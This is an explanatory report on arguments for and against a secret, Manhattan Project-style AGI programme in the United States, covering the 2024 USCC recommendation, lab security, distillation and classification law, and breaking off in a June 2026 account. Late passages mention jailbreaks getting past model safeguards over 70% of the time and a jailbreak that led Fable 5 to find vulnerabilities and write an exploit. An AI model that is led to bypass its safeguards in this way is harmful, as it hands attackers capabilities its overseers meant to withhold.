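# National-security arguments for keeping AGI secret in the United States and China

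## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some American officials and analysts believe that the country that builds it first will gain a large military and economic advantage. They conclude that the United States should build it in a guarded national project to keep it from rivals, above all China. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret Second World War programme that produced the first atomic bombs. The comparison gained official standing on November 19, 2024, when a commission that advises Congress made a similar programme for AGI the top recommendation in its yearly list.

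That body is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the Commission). Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China bears on national security and to recommend laws and other measures, according to the web page for USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission cannot make law or give orders to an agency. It can put an idea before legislators with bipartisan backing, and in 2024 the backing was complete: the letter at the front of the summary volume, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), records that all twelve commissioners voted for the report. It contains 32 recommendations, of which the commissioners picked out ten as the most important. The AGI project heads the ten. (They voted on the report as a whole, so the vote reveals little about how strongly each of them felt about this item.)

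### What the Commission asked for

The commissioners want Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They name two specific measures, both concerning resources.

The proposal would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding to hire AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that takes on a five-year construction project has reason to fear that the money will stop in the second year. Multiyear authority lets an agency make longer commitments.

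The other is a "DX rating" for items in what USCC calls the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a private supplier's queue. An order rated DO goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Suppose a maker of power transformers has promised its next fifty units to a car plant, and a DX order then arrives from a contractor building a data centre for the AGI project. If the manufacturer cannot fill both orders on time, it has to fill the data centre's first. The commissioners did not list which items should get the rating. Chips are the obvious candidate, but a data centre also needs cooling equipment, cable and a great deal of electrical hardware.

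The Commission's definition of AGI is harder to work with because it sets two different standards. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that these would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system exactly as good as people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second. The second is well above the usual meaning of AGI and closer to what researchers call superintelligence. This inconsistency matters in a proposal for a race to AGI, because nobody could say when the United States had won or when the special contracts and priorities should lapse. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the Commission, repeats the wording.

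The recommendation does not mention secrecy. The commissioners do not ask for classification, which is the government's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for passing it on. They also do not ask for security clearances, closed laboratories or limits on what companies publish. The omission is probably deliberate, because the commissioners specified classification elsewhere on the same list. In the tenth item, they ask the intelligence agencies for a "classified assessment" of how well they can spot Chinese preparations for war. However, the Commission also keeps a classified annex for some of what it learns in briefings, so the public text may not include everything its members think.

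The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), comes closer to the question of secrecy when it discusses open and closed models. In July 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, cut off access to its services from China. It could do so because users reached its models only through its own servers. A company can't cut off access in this way to a model it has published for download, and the Commission's staff noted that Chinese developers had built much of their early progress on American models of that kind. The chapter doesn't propose restricting open models. Its closest recommendation is to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies, on the ground that such seats give them sensitive information.

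The commissioners also ask in the 2024 report for stronger export controls, which require permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. These controls would keep technology from China without hiding it from the American public.

The proposal therefore suggests secrecy only through its comparison to the Manhattan Project. A week after publication, The Washington Times (2024) described the Commission's model as the "secret" wartime crash project. The wartime project was indeed secret, but the commissioners had not asked for secrecy in theirs.

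### What a project could hide

A secret AGI project could hide three separate things, and an argument for hiding one may be weak when applied to another.

The first is the model itself, which consists of numbers called weights that are set by training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT private. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and Luong reports that by March 2026 Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

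A developer's methods are the data mix, training recipe and computing-cluster design it used to make the model. In one of Luong's examples, American laboratories put considerable engineering skill into turning microfilm and physical archives into usable training data. They have strong commercial reasons to keep such know-how as a trade secret. Most models that people call open are only open-weight, which means that anyone may download the weights but the training data and methods may stay private. A rival that copies the weights gets the current model, but it would be better placed to build the next one if it learned the methods.

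A developer can also keep secret the fact that it has built AGI at all. The atomic bomb is the clearest precedent, since the American public did not know that its government had one until August 1945. The equivalent for AI would be a government laboratory that trained a system meeting the Commission's definition and secretly used it for codebreaking or weapons design. Hiding a model's existence requires keeping its weights private, but weights can be private when the model is publicly known, as with ChatGPT.

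Delaying a product is different from all of these. Luong notes that in late 2025 the press was already reporting on an unreleased Meta model, codenamed Avocado, which was due early the next year and which the company might keep closed. Companies hold models back because testing is unfinished or computing power is short, and they usually intend to sell them eventually. Meta could also have changed its mind at any time. Under classification, the government makes that decision, and an employee who discloses classified information may go to prison.

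### The commissioners' case and the evidence about China

Two commissioners defended the proposal to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had first suggested the idea to his colleagues, said that the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also been contracts with industry. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is fair as far as procurement is concerned, since the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford. But DuPont worked under wartime secrecy, which the commissioners do not discuss in the published interview.

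Kuiken's main argument was that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. When Axios raised the danger that people might lose control of such a system, he answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". This answer addresses who should own a controllable AGI. On whether AGI would be controllable, he said only that there were risks along the way and that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, did not expect the administration to refuse all regulation. He worried more that Americans would be complacent while China surged ahead.

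Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that China was racing to AGI. Critics replied that the report offered no evidence for this, and the text largely supports the critics. The AI pages of the chapter describe a 2017 government plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030, a campaign to work AI into the ordinary economy, heavy state spending on chips, and military purchasing. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, and the largest group of those was for autonomous vehicles. This is evidence that the government wants to lead in AI and arm itself with it, but none of it concerns a programme to build AGI. USCC uses the term "AGI" in the recommendation but not in the analysis meant to support it.

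The same pages describe China as behind the United States. Industry insiders interviewed by the New York Times estimated a gap of at least a year in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman estimated at least two. The staff also refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and call OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These errors are small, but they make it doubtful that a specialist checked the draft of a chapter whose first recommendation was a national crash programme.

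Kuiken had already given a partial reply when he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His argument has some merit, because a hidden Chinese project would leave few traces in public sources. But if a lack of evidence is itself a reason to hurry, it is hard to see what finding about China could count against an American project.

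In January 2025, before Kuiken's interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was surprisingly close to the most capable models of the time. R1 supports his view of China's capability, since it showed that Chinese laboratories could approach the best American systems despite export controls on chips. It is much weaker evidence about China's intentions, because DeepSeek published the model's weights, which would be odd in a secret race. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, which suggests that there is no race at all.

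### What came of it

In February 2025, with the proposal before them, members of Congress were mostly occupied with reconciliation, the procedure for passing budget bills by simple majority, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. The federal effort modeled on the Manhattan Project came instead from the executive branch. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department inherited the bomb project's laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, spoke in 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2".

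In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Commission had also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but for a different project, and the Genesis Mission is more modest than the comparison suggests. Its stated purpose is to speed up science, not to race to AGI. The department is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, and to train models and AI agents there that speed up research. Companies and universities can take part. The mission is public, though existing rules on classification and cybersecurity apply to the platform where relevant.

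The Commission's attention has shifted too. In her March 2026 staff paper, Luong describes China as trying to win at AI "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". She leaves open whether China chose this approach or resorted to it because it lacked chips. The approach fits badly with the 2024 proposal, which assumes that one side wins by reaching AGI first. If the advantage comes from millions of factories and offices using good, cheap models, an American project could reach AGI first and still leave much of the contest undecided.

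The commission's later annual reports moved in the same direction. The 2025 report made 28 recommendations, and its special studies covered manufacturing innovation, energy and competition in space, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, 2026, has a chapter on China's effort to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. The report also found that export controls are keeping China's military behind in AI, according to Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026).

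Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations for 2026 does not mention an AGI programme. It describes independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses, such as critical infrastructure, and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not crowd out American needs. The full list could still include a renewed call for a Manhattan Project, but a news report focused on AI and chips would probably have mentioned it. New leadership does not explain the change, since Schriver now chairs the Commission and Kuiken is his vice chair.

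## The argument for secrecy and the objections to it

The Commission's comparison only implied secrecy, but other Americans have argued for it openly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on more than 100 interviews to work out how a guarded government project might run. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) is more moderate. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length on the harm of excessive government secrecy, doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary, but he wants the government to treat the riskiest models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

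None of them sets the argument out as a list, but it rests on five premises:

1. The first country to hold AGI gains a large strategic advantage.
2. The advantage lasts only as long as the country's lead.
3. Disclosure or theft shortens the lead.
4. A project can keep its secrets.
5. Secrecy costs less than it saves.

The last three may hold for a project's weights but not for its methods or its existence.

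### What the first holder would gain

The advocates expect much more than an ordinary technological edge. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner writes that perhaps only nuclear weapons have given a comparable military advantage. Harris and Harris call the advantage decisive and possibly permanent. They are all writing about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. They expect AGI to lead to it through an intelligence explosion, in which AGI takes over AI research and millions of copies working around the clock improve their successors faster than human researchers could. Without an intelligence explosion, AGI is more like a vast, cheap and skilled workforce, which is valuable but doesn't obviously let its owner dictate terms to a nuclear power.

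Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the strong form of this premise. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no rational leader would try to disarm a nuclear rival, because warheads are easier to hide than to find and a single successful strike could do intolerable damage. He expects limits in conventional war too, since competent opponents avoid being predictable and, in Ukraine, each advance in drones has been met with jammers and netting. He concludes that leaders who understand this will have little incentive for secrecy or a crash programme. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, AGI would likewise not bring dominance automatically, and Washington and Beijing could each gain or lose influence as it arrives.

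The reply is that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine sensors that reveal submarines at sea, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the same worry about a first strike against a rival's arsenal. An essay in Lawfare calls this a more important question than who builds AGI first. Weisiger's argument is weaker against an AGI that invents new weapons than against one that uses familiar ones. But the new weapons are speculative, and they would have to work almost perfectly to prevent retaliation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that even an ingenious attack on an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

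A large advantage short of dominance would still be worth protecting, as governments protect the designs of stealth aircraft, but the drawbacks of secrecy could outweigh it.

The nuclear comparison also misleads about how harm and benefit arise. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) points out that a launched warhead does its damage directly, whereas the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it at scale. She cites two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a general-purpose capability to the public. The benefits of AI also come largely through use. A stored bomb can influence other governments as long as they know about it. A country that keeps AGI secret can use it for some codebreaking and weapons research, but it loses most of the economic gain and cannot deter governments that don't know the capability exists.

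### How long a lead lasts

Aschenbrenner cares about the length of the lead partly for safety. He argues that a lead of one to two years would let the United States slow down at the dangerous moment and check that its systems were under control, while a lead of one to two months would leave no time for that. Harris and Harris write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

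The claim that the advantage may be permanent is hard to reconcile with the premise that it ends when the lead does. If an early advantage can become permanent, secrecy is needed only until it does, but if rivals always catch up, secrecy only delays them.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study by the economist Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, modelled both possibilities. The model follows a leading and a following economy for 20 years and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. The leader has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mostly made the divergent runs more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the share in which the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income rose from 46%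 with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. Of all the runs that reached this extreme, 96% involved self-reinforcing AI progress.

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of that self-reinforcement evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so more than half the runs began with a positive value. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

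The way he set the top of the range is more useful here, because secrecy enters the calculation. He starts from software efficiency that doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms. If automated research quadruples the pace, the extra growth is three times 1.4, or 4.2. He assumes that half of this affects the overall quality of AI and that a quarter of the benefit stays with the leader after imitation and leaks:

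0.25 × 0.5 × 4.2 ≈ 0.5

The quarter is a simplifying assumption. If secrecy raised it to a half, the result would double. If everything leaked, it would fall to zero, and the lead would no longer help the leader extend it. In this model, secrecy helps the leader more by letting it keep a larger share of each later discovery than by adding months to the initial lead.

### What a leak costs

Aschenbrenner argued that both the weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for making better models, need protection. In 2024 he thought protecting the methods was more urgent, because a stolen copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would do China little good, while the methods for AGI were already being developed. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, two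 years of secrets would be equivalent to a tenfold larger computing cluster, and four years to a hundredfold larger one. By comparison, he estimated that American chip controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which the United States loses its lead through theft and sabotage. An American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, Chinese intelligence copies what it needs, saboteurs quietly slow the Americans down, and Chinese companies finish the work. Whether Chinese companies could do so depends on chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models, while Aschenbrenner thinks China could outbuild the United States.

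A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. The rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions, for example in mathematics or programming, and collects the answers, along with the working if it can get it. It discards answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can use distillation to copy the abilities of the public models on which American military systems depend, without breaching those systems.

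OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek developed R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Tschirhart and Stockton. They describe distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights, but this is imprecise because the copy has its own weights and imitates the original's behaviour. Distillation still requires a decent model to start from, and that model learns only from the original's answers to the questions it is asked.

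An owner can slow distillation by limiting access and watching for suspicious patterns of use, but the only complete defence is to give no outsider access, which also means giving up the customers. A compromise is to sell last year's model and keep this year's internal, so that distillation gives rivals only last year's abilities. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) observes that a rival who waits for public releases stays a follower, and would have to steal the unreleased models to catch up. That is a real argument for delaying release, but a company can delay release without hiding that the newer model exists.

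### A worked example

Suppose that the United States completes AGI on January 1 and that China, without a leak, would complete its own nine months later. These numbers are invented. If there is a leak, the U.S. lead is the time from January 1 to the leak plus the time China still needs after it.

If China gets the weights on the first day and needs a month to set them up on its own chips, the nine-month lead shrinks to one month. If it gets only the method, it has to spend three months training its own model, so the lead shrinks to three months.

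How much the news alone would help China depends on how hard it was already working. Suppose China was nine months behind. If it was already working at full capacity, the news might help it drop some dead ends and save a tenth of the remaining time, or about 27 days. But if its leaders had committed only half of the available people and chips because they doubted that AGI was near, and the news convinced them to commit the rest, the remaining work would take four and a half months instead of nine.

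| What China gets | Lead left if China was at full effort | Lead left if China was at half effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 9 months |
| The news, after six months | 8.7 months | 7.5 months |
| The news, on day one | 8.1 months | 4.5 months |
| The method, on day one | 3 months | 3 months |
| The weights, on day one | 1 month | 1 month |

Hiding AGI for six months therefore preserves three months of the lead against a half-hearted rival, but less than three weeks against one that was already racing. This weakens the case of some advocates of secrecy. Harris and Harris write that the race to superintelligence is already on, and if they are right, hiding the existence of AGI gains little. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger here, since he thought in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. If the congressional testimony that AGI is not the goal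 of Chinese policymakers still holds, that also makes the news that AGI exists more valuable. But an administration that publicly launched a Manhattan Project for AGI would give much of that news away at the start. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists notes the contradiction in calling publicly for such a project, when nobody did so for the original because it was secret.

### Whether a project could keep its secrets

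Aschenbrenner thinks that an AGI project could keep its secrets. He argues that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms keep strategies secret even though an employee could explain them in an hour. To protect against a determined state, he wants data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in secure government rooms, intense vetting and constant monitoring. He cites a security expert's estimate that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of China stealing the model weights to below 10%.

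Tschirhart and Stockton show how far that is from ordinary practice. They use a RAND scale of five security levels. The lowest stops hobbyist hackers, and the highest has to stop organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware and read a building's electromagnetic emissions. According to Delaney and Acharya, Google described its security for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, as aligned with level two.

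Staff are harder to secure than buildings. By some counts, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and background checks can take months or years. A project that rejected all of these researchers would lose much of the talent it needs, and strict rules might drive others to start-ups. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the highest security level would apply only to the small groups working directly with a frontier model's weights, because most laboratory work doesn't require access to them. Restricting those groups would help protect the weights, but it would do little to protect methods, which researchers carry in their heads.

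Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Their evidence comes largely from anonymous insiders, and parts of their report are blacked out, so outsiders can't judge it well. If they are right, it is unclear why Chinese laboratories haven't already caught up. The thieves may be getting less than the insiders fear, or stolen methods may be less useful without enough chips to apply them.

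The existence of a project is probably the hardest thing to hide. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched Western journals for responses to his work on uranium fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. (Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter was not Moscow's first warning.)

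The physicists revealed their secret work when they stopped publishing, because they had published freely until shortly before. Silence from the top AI laboratories would be less revealing now, since by Aschenbrenner's account they had already stopped publishing their advances for commercial reasons. But a government project would leave other traces, because well-known researchers would disappear from their companies and the project would have to order chips and find electricity.

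Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to learn of a secret AGI project whether or not the American public does. In the worked example, the American lead would be five months if spies told half-hearted Chinese leaders about AGI after one month, and four and a half months if the Americans announced it on the first day. Keeping the American public uninformed would therefore add two weeks to the lead.

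### The price of secrecy

Aschenbrenner accepts that tight security slows research, but he would rather have the United States progress at 90% of full speed and keep its advantage than progress at full speed and have rivals steal everything at once. Those aren't the only two possibilities. A project that would take two years at full speed takes almost 27 months at 90%, so the slowdown alone uses up nearly three months of a nine-month lead. On the invented numbers above, that delay is worth accepting to protect the weights or the method, but not to hide the news from a rival already at full effort.

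Kokotajlo's objection is more about safety than speed. He defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that matches the best human specialist at every cognitive task. He guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, though he gives no data for this. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer while they used the system to build stronger ones. During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and would be reluctant to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believed to be safe. If the systems were safe, the same few people would hold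 unprecedented power.

He used to believe the opposite, because he feared that openness would set off a race that someone careless might win. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He now wants companies to publish what their internal models can do and why they think those models are safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models under monitoring. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. He concedes that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he does not propose publishing the weights.

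Delaney and Acharya also worry about hidden models but ask for less. They approve of companies testing models internally for months before release, and they suggest letting security firms use that time to repair weaknesses that the new model can find. But they object that policymakers and outside auditors can't see models that may already help with cyberattacks or weapons design. They want companies to tell the government about their strongest internal systems, and the government to help protect those systems from theft. Officials with security clearances could receive such reports without rivals learning anything. This would meet much of Delaney and Acharya's objection, but not Kokotajlo's, because those officials might belong to the small group whose judgement he distrusts.

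Rivals could also attack a secret project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state's bid for an AI monopoly threatens the survival of other states, whether it succeeds or loses control of what it builds. Other states would therefore try to stop it, perhaps starting with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, in the extreme, resorting to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their recommendations for keeping it stable include transparency into data centres. They still want strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

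Delaney is less sure that the threat would work. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would mount attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are personal judgements, and he notes that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

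A perfectly hidden project would be safe from sabotage because nobody would know to attack it, but a partly hidden one could be in more danger than an open one if rivals knew of the project but not how close it was to success, and had to plan for the worst. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely despite security measures, which makes partial secrecy more likely. He concludes that if the two countries are to hold each other back in this way, American laboratories should not aim for the highest level of security, because China needs to be able to see what they are doing.

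## Can the United States classify frontier AI?

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him at a meeting that they could make parts of mathematics secret. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz had objected that regulating AI as a technology might lead to banning certain kinds of mathematics. According to Fortune, Andreessen said the officials' "verbatim" reply was that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that "we're absolutely capable of doing that again for AI".

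The evidence for this remark is the investors' own recollection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disputed a different part of Andreessen's story, the claim that the administration wanted to leave AI to a few large companies under its control. "I don't think it's true," he said in an interview covered by Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies but had never heard such a plan, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. He did not discuss the classification of mathematics in his answer.

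The comparison with physics is partly right. The US government kept most of its research on fusion power secret until 1958. But nuclear physicists kept publishing a great deal, and officials could control the secret work partly because the government paid for it and owned the laboratories. By contrast, private companies do most frontier AI research, and the linear algebra it uses has been in textbooks for generations.

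### What existing law reaches

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They must also judge that disclosure could damage national security, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A training method that OpenAI's staff invent with OpenAI's money does not meet the first requirement, however dangerous it is, but it could if they invented it under a government contract.

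The Commission's AGI project, which was to run through contracts with AI companies, could therefore make much private work eligible for classification without a new law. Lending the government a finished model for testing probably would not make the model eligible, since the company would still decide who else could have it.

Patent secrecy orders can apply to private inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect a patent application, and if they think publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. Because the process starts with a patent application, it does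 not cover an AI laboratory that keeps its training recipe as a trade secret instead of seeking a patent.

Export controls do not require an application or government ownership. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of defence technology. Both departments can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that AI laboratories risk making deemed exports every day, because their foreign employees use internal models that may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public ones.

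In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Commerce Department's controls generally do not cover published information, so they do little to restrict an open-weight model after its release.

### Nuclear secrets and the models that might hold them

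The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, but only for nuclear information. Nuclear-weapons data is "born secret", meaning that it counts as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government, without an official having to classify it. Passing it on is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

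In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could well be secret, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. Whether the model itself could be secret depends, in their view, on whether its owner can keep the information from getting out. If a company runs the model on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If it publishes weights from which users can extract a bomb design, the weights, or the part that holds the design, may have been secret since the model learned the design in training. The company would then have given restricted data to everyone who downloaded the weights, and could not get it back.

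Much depends on how well a model's filters work. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time, so a closed model is not clearly on the safe side of Zhang and Henderson's line. A company might argue that it had no reason to expect harm, but several companies have publicly warned that their models could soon help with nuclear weapons, and Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use those warnings against them. Even if the courts accepted all of this, the Act would not cover a model that was highly capable at hacking or biology but could not provide useful information about nuclear weapons.

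Export law has a similar problem with outputs. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to evade their safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably need an export licence in at least one category of weapon or military equipment, though the testers did not build anything to test the answers. Just Security concludes that a company that runs a closed model is probably the legal exporter of such an answer. The company could therefore be liable for the answer, but this would not make the model secret.

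### Research as speech

Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews. The government sued, conceding that the science was public but arguing that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had disclosed before. The judge in *United States v. The Progressive* temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information.

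No higher court ever ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret. The decision does not bind other courts. It also offers little guidance on dangers that remain partly speculative, because the article concerned a weapon whose power nobody doubted.

Congress could write a similar law for AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it would have to, because courts expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of such importance. The paper's main concern is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Forbidding researchers to publish a classified AI result would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To get one, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.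 That standard comes from the 1971 case in which the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown destructive power that could meet this standard. The government now has better evidence, at least about hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. But a judge would still ask what immediate harm a particular research paper would do, and a new training method may be several steps away from any attack.

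Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, because people write, read and discuss algorithms, while weights are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software. The appeals court treated source code written for people to read as speech but did not extend that protection to code that only a computer reads. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it suggests how judges might reason but is not binding.

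If Mark and Scher are right, the government would have the most trouble classifying methods, which were Aschenbrenner's first priority. That difficulty matters less while companies choose to keep their methods secret, but it would matter a great deal if a university team found an important method and wanted to publish it.

Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend in court than banning research. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government must justify each refusal.

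### June 2026: testing, a directive and a request

The Trump administration chose voluntary testing instead of licences. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft of its executive order would have required a 90-day government review of new models. Trump rejected that draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

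On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code security, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. Because the tests measure hacking ability, the order does not cover a model simply for being AGI.

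Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two versions of a model it had released on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it turned both versions off for everyone.

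*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the letter referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The letter gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

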